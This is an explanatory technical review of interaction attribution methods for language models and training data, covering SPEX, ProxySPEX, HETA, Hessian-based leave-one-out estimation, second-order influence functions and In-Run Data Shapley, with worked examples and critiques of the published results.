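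The negative results for SHAP mostly reflect a mismatch between the score and the test. Kang and colleagues explain that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output on the full input, not to predict outputs on partial ones. Suppose a prompt contains ten identical documents, any one of which is enough for the answer. Each has a Shapley value of 1/10, so a surrogate that adds up the values of the documents present predicts 0.5 when half are missing. The true value is 1, as it is for almost every random subset, because the model still gives the answer. Always predicting the average would be nearly perfect, and by comparison the Shapley values get an R² of about −280, even though 1/10 each is a sensible division of the credit. In long prompts, errors in estimating the Shapley values may lower the R² further.

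In the height example, which has less redundancy, Shapley values predict the eight outcomes with an R² of 0.64. The best surrogate without interactions reaches 0.73, and adding pairwise interactions raises this to 0.93.

Good predictions don't guarantee that the groups are meaningful. HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX's strongest interactions contained more of these sentences than the strongest interactions from other indices. In one prompt with 128 sentences, the most important group of three was exactly the three labelled sentences. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the labels only list the sentences and don't show how their facts combine. The test can therefore confirm that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but not that the model uses them together as the interaction implies.

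Changing the prompt can test this more directly. Kang and colleagues rewrote the trolley problem so that the trolley heads away from the five people on the track, and asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that an interaction among four words (both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever") pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Butler, Kang and colleagues report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" barely helped, while replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

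This is good evidence that the model was responding to the familiar wording of the original puzzle. A control that replaced four other words would make the evidence stronger, since any extensive rewording might make the prompt less recognisable. The explanation applies only to this model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed about as often, but its strongest interactions involved other words, including "you haven't yet" in a closing remark about stretching. That remark should have made the correct answer more obvious, but removing it raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

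### ProxySPEX and its hierarchy

Tens of thousands of calls are too many for most large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by using another pattern in the Fourier terms. When a large group has a strong term, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. They measure this with the direct subset rate. For each of the strongest terms, they remove one member of the group at a time and count how often the remaining group is also among the strongest terms. Suppose the four strongest terms belong to the empty group, part 1, part 2, and the pair of parts 1 and 3. The first three count fully. The pair counts half, because removing part 3 leaves part 1, which is on the list, but removing part 1 leaves part 3, which is not. The rate is the average of the four, 7/8.

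The rate was above 80% for 20 film reviews rated by DistilBERT and 20 captioned images processed by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Some of this regularity comes from the Fourier form itself. If an answer appears only when two documents are both present, the terms for each document and for the pair all have size 1/4, so the smaller groups are automatically as strong as the larger one.

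The method has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the parts and run the model on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier terms.
4. Keep the largest terms, and refit their sizes to the measurements if this improves predictions on held-out data.

The conversion is exact and needs no further model calls. For example, the height example can be reproduced by a tree that first checks whether C is present and predicts 1 if it is. If C is absent, the tree checks A and then B, and predicts 1 only if both are present. To convert the tree, the program starts at the bottom and combines the two branches at each check. Half of their sum gives the coefficients of the existing terms, and half of their difference gives the coefficients of the same terms with the checked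 part added. At the check for B, the branches predict 0 without B and 1 with it, which gives a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for B. Repeating this for A and C yields all eight terms listed above.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, the regression behind ContextCite, on the same three kinds of text task and on captioned images. For prompts with n parts, they used between 2n log₂(n) and 8n log₂(n) calls to the model, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 parts. ProxySPEX predicted the model's output 15 to 25% better than LASSO on average. It kept improving with more calls, while LASSO levelled off because it has no terms for groups of parts. With so few calls, SPEX was at best competitive with LASSO.

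The tenfold saving over SPEX was measured on film reviews with DistilBERT and captioned images with CLIP, both far smaller than the models behind current assistants. The saving in computing time, including the time to fit the trees, was about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the images. For the two question-answering tasks, the main text lists Llama models with eight billion parameters, while the appendix lists one with three billion. Even the larger size is modest, and these experiments don't show whether the same savings hold for a frontier model.

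Trees can also miss interactions that lack the hierarchy. In the simplified double negative, the average rating is 0 whether or not "never" is present, and likewise for "fails". Checking one word does not improve the prediction, so a tree that adds one check at a time may never combine the two. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with artificial games that had strong terms for groups of five and none for the smaller groups inside them. SPEX doesn't depend on smaller groups, so it is the safer choice when an investigator suspects such a pattern.

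Another limitation is that ProxySPEX reports the trees' interactions, which may differ from the model's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction. Interaction indices are additive, so the model's score for a group is the trees' score plus the score of whatever the trees failed to predict. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, estimates this second score from the same model calls. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data.

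The correction can do more harm than good for large groups, because its variance can grow in proportion to n^(k − 1), where n is the total number of parts and k is the number in each group. With 100 parts, that factor is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for groups of three. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 parts or when the number of calls is much larger than this factor.

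### More models, and small changes to the prompt

SPEX and ProxySPEX both depend on most interactions being negligible. Two studies support this assumption for other language models, though only on short inputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that most interactions were negligible in samples of 20 inputs across several models and datasets. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 open models on multiple-choice questions and measured every subset of the words. The strongest 3 to 5% of the terms were enough to closely reproduce the models' outputs.

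One of the questions used by Qin and colleagues asks which of four animals does not lay eggs, and 13 of its words can receive credit. They use two kinds of terms, one for groups that must be complete and one for groups in which any member is enough, which makes 16,384 terms. Even three per cent of these is about 490, far more than a person could read. A theorem shows that the terms add up to the model's output on every subset of the words, and Qin and colleagues cite it as support for treating interactions as the model's patterns of inference. The theorem alone is no evidence of how a model works, because any table of values has such a decomposition, even one filled with random numbers.

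Their most important finding for an audit is that trivial changes to the text around a question, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", can greatly change some interactions. When they made such a change to the question about eggs, the term for "lay" and "eggs" only went from 0.62 to 0.61. The term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the correct answer to a wrong one.

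When a change like this altered the answer, about half of the strong interactions changed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them either changed sign or at least doubled or halved in size. Interactions were more stable in larger models and in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, mainly when they involved few words. Interactions among many words remained the least stable. An auditor who reports that four sentences jointly caused an answer should repeat the measurement with slightly different formatting, because a large interaction in one version of the prompt may be absent from another.

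## Second derivatives with respect to the prompt

SPEX and ProxySPEX find interactions by running the model on many versions of the prompt. An investigator who has the model's weights can also compute derivatives, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train models, computes the first derivative for every number in the input in a single pass that takes only a few times as long as one model call. Second derivatives take more computation, but they describe how the effect of one input depends on another.

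### Gradient, Hessian and Taylor expansion

Derivatives require inputs that can change gradually, whereas a text is either in the prompt or not. Suppose each of the three texts about height has a dial that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and let a, b and c be the settings. The function

f = ab + c − abc

gives the correct value for every combination of zeros and ones, and its coefficients are the Harsanyi dividends.

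The gradient is the list of first derivatives, each of which measures how quickly f changes when one dial turns and the others stay still. The derivatives are b − bc for text A, a − ac for text B and 1 − ab for text C. At the full prompt, where every dial is at 1, all three are 0. These values equal the leave-one-out scores because f changes at a constant rate as any single dial turns.

The Hessian is the table of second derivatives. Its entry for A and C measures how A's first derivative changes as C's dial turns. At the full prompt, the table is:

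| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The negative entries show that C can replace either half of the inference. The entry for A and B is 1 − c, which is 0 when C is present, so the Hessian does not show the synergy between them.

A Taylor expansion uses the derivatives at one point to predict the function elsewhere. If x, y and z are the amounts by which the investigator turns down A, B and C, the expansion around the full prompt is

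f = 1 − xz − yz + xyz

The 1 is the value of the full prompt. There are no first-order terms because the gradient is zero. The two negative terms come from the Hessian. The xyz term comes from the third derivative, so a second-order expansion leaves it out.

| Texts removed | True value | First-order prediction | Second-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
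| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The second-order prediction is correct for every removal of one or two texts. When all three are removed, it subtracts 1 for losing A and C and another 1 for losing B and C, but the actual drop is only 1.

### Derivatives away from the full prompt

A real model's output rarely changes at a constant rate. Suppose the probability of an answer follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(5 − 10w)), where w is the dial for the only document. The probability is 0.993 with the document and 0.007 without it. The curve is almost flat at the top, so the gradient at the full prompt predicts that removing the document would lower the probability by only 0.07. Including the second derivative raises the prediction to 0.39, which is still less than half of the true fall of 0.99.

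Integrated Gradients averages each input's first derivative along a path, which avoids relying on a single point. The path starts from a baseline, such as an empty prompt, and moves all the inputs together towards their actual values. The method then multiplies each input's average derivative by that input's total change. In the height example, all three dials have the same setting t at each point on the path. Text A's derivative is then t − t², which averages 1/6, and text C's is 1 − t², which averages 2/3.

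These are the Shapley values, and the two methods always agree for a function like this one. A random order is equivalent to giving each text an independent arrival time, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. If a text arrives at time t, each of the others has arrived before it with probability t. Setting a text's dial to t has the same effect on the average as including that text with probability t.

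In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) extended this method to pairs of inputs as Integrated Hessians. It applies the averaging a second time, to the scores, which divides each input's score among its interactions. For the texts about height, the pair A and B scores 5/36, while A paired with C and B paired with C each score −1/9. Unlike the Hessian at the full prompt, the signs of these scores show both the synergy and the redundancy. As with baseline Shapley, the scores depend on the chosen baseline.

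Second derivatives also require a smooth model. Many neural networks contain a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. It consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. *H-Sets*, a 2026 method for image classifiers, therefore replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation. It starts from a pixel with a high Integrated Gradients score, adds the pixels whose Hessian entries with it are large, and repeats the search from those. On ImageNet photographs, this took an average of 16 to 46 seconds per image, depending on the classifier. Integrated Gradients took at most a quarter of a second.

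### Curvature in a language model

A language model turns each discrete token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. With 512 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, the Hessian has about 4.4 trillion entries, too many to compute or store. A program can instead compute a Hessian-vector product, which is the Hessian multiplied by one chosen direction. This product describes how the whole gradient changes when the input moves in that direction, and computing it takes only a few times as long as computing a gradient.

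In the height example, a direction that changes only C gives −1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. A single product therefore shows how one text interacts with all the others near the current prompt.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use such products to score the tokens of a prompt. Each score describes a token's effect on one token of the answer, called the target. HETA works as follows:

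1. Follow the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, through all the layers to the target. Weight each path by the size of the information it carries, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Token i's share is its gate, M.
2. Choose a random direction that moves each number in token i's embedding up or down by 1 and leaves all other tokens alone. Compute the Hessian-vector product, keep only the entries that belong to token i, and add up their absolute values. The average over several random directions is the curvature term, S.
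3. Mask token i, run the model again, and compare the probabilities of all possible target tokens before and after. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is a token's probability before masking and q its probability afterwards. This is the masking term, I.
4. Combine the three numbers:

score = M × (βS + γI)

Pramanik and colleagues set both β and γ to 0.5.

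### What HETA's formula measures

Pramanik and colleagues describe the curvature term as capturing interaction effects, but it captures only those between the numbers inside one token's embedding. Step 2 moves one token and uses only that token's own entries in the Hessian, so it leaves out the entries for interactions between tokens.

In the height example, this gives all three texts a HETA score of 0, whatever their gates. With one dial per text, each text's own entry is on the diagonal of the Hessian, where every entry is 0. The masking term is also 0, because removing any one text leaves the answer unchanged. An appendix to the paper instead defines the curvature term as the sum of a token's whole rows in the Hessian. That definition would give 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, but the paper's main formula and algorithm both use the narrower one.

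The curvature term also doesn't estimate the effect of removing a token, because HETA uses random changes of a fixed size, whereas the second-order part of a Taylor expansion depends on the actual change in the embedding. The same fixed change is relatively smaller in a model whose embeddings have larger values, which alters the balance between the curvature and masking terms.

Pramanik and colleagues motivate the use of second derivatives with functions that have flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero although a larger change to the input would affect the output. One of their examples is softplus, log(1 + e^z), for z far below zero. But softplus has almost no curvature there either. At z = −10, its first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045. A second-order expansion predicts that raising z to 0 would increase the output by about 0.003, but the true increase is 0.69.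 Masking can reveal such an effect because it makes a large change to the input, so in this example HETA's masking term would detect the effect that the paper says curvature detects.

None of the three terms can be negative, so HETA does not show whether a token supports or opposes the answer. Suppose the model gives "Charlie" a probability of 0.9 and "Bob" a probability of 0.1. If masking one token changes both to 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If masking another token raises "Charlie" to 0.99, the divergence is 0.14. The second token was making the answer less likely, but it still gets a positive score. An auditor would need to check whether the probability of the actual answer rose or fell, which requires no extra model calls.

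Pramanik and colleagues argue that attention weights show where a model attends, not what affects its output, yet their gate consists largely of attention weights. A token will therefore score low if little attention flows from it to the target, even if masking it greatly changes the answer.

### HETA's results

Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods, including ContextCite and Integrated Gradients. They used the open models Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-J (6B), Phi-3-Medium (14B) and Llama-3.1-70B. The prompts came from three existing datasets: one with distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", one with questions about why characters in short stories act as they do, and one with biographies for the model to continue.

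The main metrics, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, measure how the output changes when the input is perturbed according to the attribution scores. HETA came first on both for every model and dataset, often by a wide margin. On GPT-J with the distracting sentences, its Soft-NC was 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the next best method.

HETA's lead is much smaller on tests that delete tokens in the order of their scores. For the same model and dataset, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.59 for a method called GiLOT and 0.52 for Integrated Gradients. The contrast with its fivefold lead on Soft-NC suggests that the larger margin depends on how Soft-NC is calculated.

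A test on the model's internal activity is more favourable to HETA. Pramanik and colleagues replaced the information that selected tokens passed to the target with information from another run, and recorded how far the probability of the correct target fell. On GPT-J, these drops had a rank correlation of 0.78 with HETA's scores, 0.49 with scores from attention alone and 0.41 with gradients. Without the gate, HETA's correlation fell to 0.53, so the gate is useful in practice despite its weak justification.

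Curvature seems to matter less than the masking term or the gate. In another test, a method succeeded if at least one of its five highest-scoring tokens belonged to the relevant evidence. The full method succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with 77% without the curvature term, 73% without the masking term, and 70% without the gate.

Some of the published numbers cannot be correct as described. To measure alignment with the evidence, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 prompts, each with an irrelevant story passage followed by a science passage that contains the answer. The alignment score is the share of credit that goes to the labelled words in the science passage minus the share that goes to the story. The shares add up to 1, so the score must lie between −1 and 1. But Pramanik and colleagues report scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and more than 2 for four of the other methods.

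GPT-4o and GPT-5 labelled the words for this test, although a table caption calls them "human-annotated". The researchers kept only the words that both models had marked. Two human experts then labelled 200 examples as a check. About 93% of the words kept matched the experts' labels, and they included 88% of the words the experts considered necessary. The labels are therefore reasonably good, but they show which words a reader needs to answer the question, and the model being tested may have relied on others.

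For four of the competing methods, all six Soft-NC and Soft-NS scores for Phi-3-Medium are identical to those for Qwen2.5-3B, to two decimal places. Two models of such different sizes are very unlikely to produce 24 matching scores, so at least one set of scores in the comparison is probably a copying error.

### HETA's run time and memory

The masking term needs one model call per token, as leave-one-out does, and the curvature term needs at least one Hessian-vector product per token as well. To save time, Pramanik and colleagues also tested a version that splits long prompts into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and approximates the Hessian with a simpler table. The paper gives these figures for a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, converted here to seconds per 1,000 prompts:

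| Model | Prompt length in tokens | Full HETA | Faster version | Peak memory, full | Peak memory, faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024 | 310 s | 180 s | 24.0 GB | 16.1 GB |
| GPT-J 6B | 1,024 | 455 s | 245 s | 53.2 GB | 31.7 GB |
| Phi-3-Medium 14B | 1,024 | 520 s | 275 s | 47.0 GB | 30.2 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B, curvature in six layers only | 2,048 | 2,360 s | 1,240 s | 74.5 GB | 49.7 GB |

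These times are too short for the method as described. Another table in the paper gives the same 455 seconds for GPT-J with 512-token prompts, or about half a second per prompt. A model call takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one call on 512 tokens takes about six trillion operations, and masking each token in turn takes about three quadrillion. An A100 performs at most about 312 trillion operations per second at the usual precision, so the masking alone would take at least ten seconds per prompt, or five if the program reused the results for the tokens before each mask.

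The memory figures for Llama-3.1-70B are also incomplete. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up 140 GB, so they fit on this processor only when compressed. Anyone planning to use HETA would benefit from timing it on their own prompts first.

### Estimating leave-one-out scores from random directions

Liaw and colleagues use higher derivatives to reduce the number of model calls that leave-one-out needs. They give each token a variable that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted). Increasing the variable reduces the attention the token receives from every later token, in every layer, and spreads the difference over the remaining tokens. At 1, the result is exactly the same as deleting the token while the others keep their positions, so the derivatives describe a path that ends in a real removal.

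A Taylor expansion predicts the effect of deleting token i alone using only the derivatives that involve no other token. The effect is the first derivative plus half of the second, a sixth of the third, and so on. Backpropagation gives all the first derivatives at once. These second derivatives are on the diagonal of the Hessian, and random directions make it possible to estimate the whole diagonal together.

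Suppose a direction g moves each dial by 1 or −1 at random. The program computes the Hessian-vector product and multiplies its entry for token i by g(i). Since g(i)² is 1, the result is

H(i, i) + the sum, over all other tokens j, of H(i, j) × g(i) × g(j)

Over many random directions, the terms in the sum average to zero, leaving H(i, i). For text A in the height example, the result is −g(A) × g(C), which is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages to 0, the correct value. Liaw and colleagues extend the method to third and higher derivatives by using random complex numbers instead of signs.

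In this calculation, interactions between tokens are noise, and the method needs an assumption to keep the noise small. Liaw and colleagues call it stability. Let ‖T(r)‖ be the square root of the sum of the squares of all the Taylor coefficients of order r. A function is stable if

‖T(r)‖ ≤ α(B)/B^r

for every order r and every positive number B, where α is a fixed function that limits the overall size. The proof sets B to 4, so the limit shrinks by a factor of four with each order.

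The limit applies to all the coefficients together, so if it doesn't grow with the prompt, only a limited number of tokens can have large coefficients. The algorithm identifies the tokens whose estimates are likely to be noisiest and measures those by actually removing them. It estimates all the others from the same random directions. For an error proportional to ε, the number of calls is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, however many tokens the prompt contains. Adapting Sam Gunn's earlier method for training data would have taken a number of calls roughly proportional to log(n)/ε² for n tokens.

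Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can do much better. Their proof uses purely quadratic functions, for which each query gives only the product of the Hessian and a few chosen directions. If the Hessian's entries are random, too few queries leave many diagonal entries partly unknown, so at least one estimate is likely to be wrong by more than ε. The number of queries required grows at the same rate as the number of calls the algorithm makes, until it reaches the number of tokens. A method that used the model's internal computation in some other way could need fewer queries.

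The guarantee is less practical than the formula suggests. With the constants from the proof, an ε of 0.01 and a 99% chance of success require about 114,000 calls. For any prompt with fewer tokens than that, removing each token in turn takes fewer calls. The constants are probably larger than necessary, but the error bound is ε times α(4), which can be large when inputs interact strongly. In the height example, α(4) is about 26 even though no value exceeds 1, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require an ε below 0.004. Most of the calls also compute derivatives of several orders at once, which takes more time and memory than an ordinary model call and requires access to the weights.

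The only test on a language model is small. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 12 short news items and asked what colour a heated coating turns. Only the seventh item contained the answer. They treated each item as one part and used the log-probability of the model's original answer as the value. The seventh item had the largest first derivative, so they measured its effect by removing it and estimated the rest from eight random directions. They repeated the experiment 128 times.

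The estimated size of the coefficients fell from the first order to the fourth. This is consistent with stability, but the evidence covers only four orders and one prompt. The new estimates also varied less than those from the adapted earlier method. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that measuring all 12 items directly might be faster. The 11 estimated items were all irrelevant to the question, so the test doesn't show how the method performs when several texts support the same answer.

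Even perfect estimates would miss redundancy, as all leave-one-out scores do. In the height example, the Hessian-vector products contain the −1 entries that show how C can replace A or B, but averaging cancels them. An investigator who suspects redundancy would learn more from the Hessian-vector product for a direction that changes only C, because it keeps C's interactions with A and B.

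## Second-order influence of training examples

Influence functions also use derivatives. They estimate how removing an example from the training data would change a model, without retraining it. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

### Deriving the influence function

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the average loss over N examples. For a language model, the loss on an example is usually the negative log-probability of its text. The investigator chooses a quantity to explain, called the target f. In an audit, f could be the negative log-probability of the answer in question, so a higher f means a less likely answer.

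Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, derive the influence of a training example z as follows:

1. Give z a small extra emphasis ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε times the loss on z. Setting ε to −1/N cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing it.
2. At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. It has to stay zero as ε changes, so the weights must move.
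3. Differentiate this condition at ε = 0. If θ stands for the weights, g(z) for the gradient of the loss on z, and H for the Hessian of the average loss, the result is H × dθ/dε + g(z) = 0. The weights therefore move at the rate −H⁻¹g(z).
4. Multiply by −1/N to get the shift in the weights when z is absent, (1/N) × H⁻¹g(z).
5. Multiply by ∇f, the gradient of the target, to get the change in the target:

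effect of removing z ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹g(z)

Although this formula contains a Hessian, it is first order in ε, the change to the data, so doubling ε doubles the predicted effect. The Hessian appears because the weights settle where the gradients of all the examples balance. Its inverse converts one example's gradient into a change in the weights, which is smaller where the loss is steeply curved. A second-order method adds terms that grow with the square of ε. This Hessian's variables are the model's weights, so it differs from the Hessian of the prompt.

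The derivation requires that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate these conditions. Researchers commonly add a small constant to the diagonal of H to make it invertible, but this moves the estimate away from the true leave-one-out effect. The full Hessian of a model with a billion weights would also have 10¹⁸ entries. A common approximation, K-FAC, replaces each layer's part of it with a product of two much smaller matrices.

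### Two near-duplicates

Calculated this way, a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. A small example shows what this sum misses. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w for every input. Eight of its ten training examples have the label 0, and the other two, which are near-duplicates, have the label 5. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets w to the average label, which is 1.

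Suppose the target is the loss on a test example with the label 0, and that this loss is 0.5. The near-duplicates pull w in the wrong direction, so retraining without one of them lowers the loss by 0.35, and retraining without both lowers it by 0.5. The influence function estimates a reduction of 0.4 for each, or 0.8 for the pair, which would make the loss −0.3, even though a squared error can't be negative.

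The sum of the influences can also be too small. If the test label is 5, the near-duplicates are helpful, and each partly makes up for the absence of the other. Removing one raises the test loss by 1.9. Removing both raises it by 4.5, but the summed influences predict an increase of only 3.2. Summed influences usually understate the effect of a redundant group in this way when an auditor wants to know which training data supported an answer.

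### Two second-order corrections

The influence function draws two straight lines, one from the data to the weights and one from the weights to the target. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct the first line by keeping the ε² term in the shift of the weights. Let S be the group, p its share of the training data, and H(S) the average Hessian of its members' losses. When the group is removed, the estimated shift is

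d − [p/(1 − p)] × (d − H⁻¹H(S)d)

where d = [1/(N(1 − p))] × H⁻¹ × the sum of the group's gradients

The factor 1/(1 − p) appears because Basu and colleagues upweight the remaining examples to keep the total weight constant. The rest of the correction matters when the group's curvature differs from the average. If the group is a fifth of the data and has twice the average curvature, removing it flattens the loss, so the model's parameters move further. The correction then increases the estimated shift by 25%, while the true increase for a quadratic loss is 33%.

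Heo and colleagues keep the straight-line estimate of the weights and expand the target to second order instead. Let u(i) = H⁻¹g(i) for each example i, let u(S) be the sum over the group, and let H(f) be the Hessian of the target. Then

effect of removing S ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · u(S) + [1/(2N²)] × u(S)ᵀ H(f) u(S)

The new term is a sum over pairs of examples, because u(S)ᵀ H(f) u(S) is the sum of κ(i, j) = u(i)ᵀ H(f) u(j) over all i and j in the group, including i = j. If the target curves upwards, κ is positive for two examples that shift the weights in similar directions and negative for two that shift them in opposite directions.

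For the two near-duplicates, the methods predict these changes:

| Method | Shift in w | Test loss, label 0 | Test loss, label 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of influences | −0.8 | −0.80 | +3.20 |
| Basu and colleagues | −1.0 | −1.00 | +4.00 |
| Heo and colleagues | −0.8 | −0.48 | +3.52 |
| Both corrections | −1.0 | −0.50 | +4.50 |
| Retraining | −1.0 | −0.50 | +4.50 |

Correcting only the weights gives the right shift but makes the first prediction of the loss worse, because it extends the linear approximation further. For the label 5, the same correction helps more than the pair term does. Using both gives exact results here because the losses are quadratic and have the same curvature.

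In a classifier, the sign of κ depends on the labels. Heo and colleagues prove that κ is positive for two similar inputs with the same label, which means they are redundant, and negative if their labels differ. The model learns more from two similar inputs with different labels together because they show the boundary between the classes. Results on three image datasets were consistent with this: average κ was highest for pairs of images within the same class, and the pairs of classes with the lowest average looked alike.

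### Tests of the two corrections

Basu and colleagues tested their correction on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum. When they removed more than 36% of a set of handwritten digits, the correction almost always improved the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by more than 40%. But on a small neural network, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimates correlated significantly with the true effects.

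Heo and colleagues compared both corrections with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. The data included images, measurements of concrete and recordings from Parkinson's patients, and the models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image classifier. They chose groups of similar examples because summed influences are known to fail for such groups. Their estimates had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than that of the ordinary influence function. Adding Basu and colleagues' correction to their own either changed little or made the results much worse. Heo and colleagues attribute this to neural network training, in which a slight change in the data can make the weights jump to a different minimum, whereas the target remains a smooth function of the weights.

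They also used the pair term to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B from a pool of about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses. For each of seven tasks, the program chose 5% of the pool, one example at a time, giving lower priority at each step to candidates that resembled those already chosen. The table shows the percentage scores after training on each selection, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the best of three competing methods that choose examples by similarity to the task.

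| Task | Random choice | Sum of influences | With pair term | Best similarity method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 46.8 | 19.4 | 52.7 | 58.4 |
| AQuA, algebra problems | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 | 24.7 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| HellaSwag, plausible endings | 56.5 | 48.7 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 77.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA, common sense | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
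| SQuAD, reading | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 76.7 |

The pair term gave the best result on five of the seven tasks. Summed influences did worse than random choice on six, probably because the examples with the highest individual scores were so similar. In a smaller experiment with images, the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes when the selection was small. But none of the competing methods in the table penalised similarity between chosen examples, so a simpler rule that enforces variety might achieve part of the gain. The seven tasks also test whether a selection is useful for training, not whether the method can find the examples behind a particular answer.

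### In-Run Data Shapley

The Shapley value divides a group's joint effect among its members. In Data Shapley, the members are the training examples, and the value of a subset is the performance of a model trained on it. Exact scores for N examples would take 2ᴺ training runs. The scores also describe an average over possible runs, although an auditor usually wants to know about one particular model. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) avoid retraining by dividing the credit at each step of a single run.

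At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, adds up their gradients, and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. Let η be the step size, and let g(val) and H(val) be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a validation example, which serves as the target. If only the examples in S had taken part in the step, this loss would have changed by approximately

v(S) = −η × the sum, over z in S, of g(val) · g(z) + (η²/2) × the sum, over all y and z in S, of g(y)ᵀ H(val) g(z)

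This game has only single terms and pair terms, so each example gets its own term and half of each pair it belongs to. The single term for z is −η g(val) · g(z) + (η²/2) g(z)ᵀ H(val) g(z). Its pair term with another example y is η² g(z)ᵀ H(val) g(y), because the pair appears twice in the double sum. Adding half of every pair term gives

φ(z) = −η g(val) · g(z) + (η²/2) × g(z)ᵀ H(val) × the sum of all gradients in the batch

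The second part is the gradient-Hessian-gradient term. Since Shapley values are additive, an example's score for the whole run is the sum of its scores at each step.

Suppose w is 1, the validation loss is w²/2, the step size is 0.1, and the batch consists of two identical examples, each with a gradient of 4. One example alone would lower w to 0.6 and reduce the loss by 0.32. Together they lower w to 0.2 and reduce the loss by 0.48. The first-order score is −0.4 for each example, so the total is −0.8, which overstates the reduction. The second-order term adds 0.16 to each score, giving −0.24 each and the correct total of −0.48. These scores are changes in loss, so helpful examples get negative scores. Wang and colleagues use negative scores for harmful text in their experiments, so anyone applying the formula has to reverse its sign to match.

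### One extra backward pass

Normal training computes only the sum of a batch's gradients, whereas the formula needs the gradient of each example. Computing them one at a time made training more than 30 times slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of the gradient. In a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, one example's gradient is the product of two lists: the layer's input a and the gradient b of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore

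(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this replaces a million multiplications with about 2,000. Backpropagation already produces both lists, so first-order scores add almost nothing to the training time. The second-order term needs one extra backward pass per step, which roughly doubles the training time.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 on the Pile, a large text collection, with copyrighted material removed. For single steps, the first-order approximation was off by less than 10% and the second-order approximation by less than 4%. The greater accuracy had little effect on the rankings. In one test, they used a new text on a similar topic to a training text as the validation example, then ranked about 320,000 training texts by score. The original training text had an average rank of 145.6 with first-order scores and 141.6 with second-order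 scores, compared with 292 for influence functions. When they deleted all texts with harmful scores and retrained, both versions reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. For these purposes, the second-order term does not justify doubling the training time.

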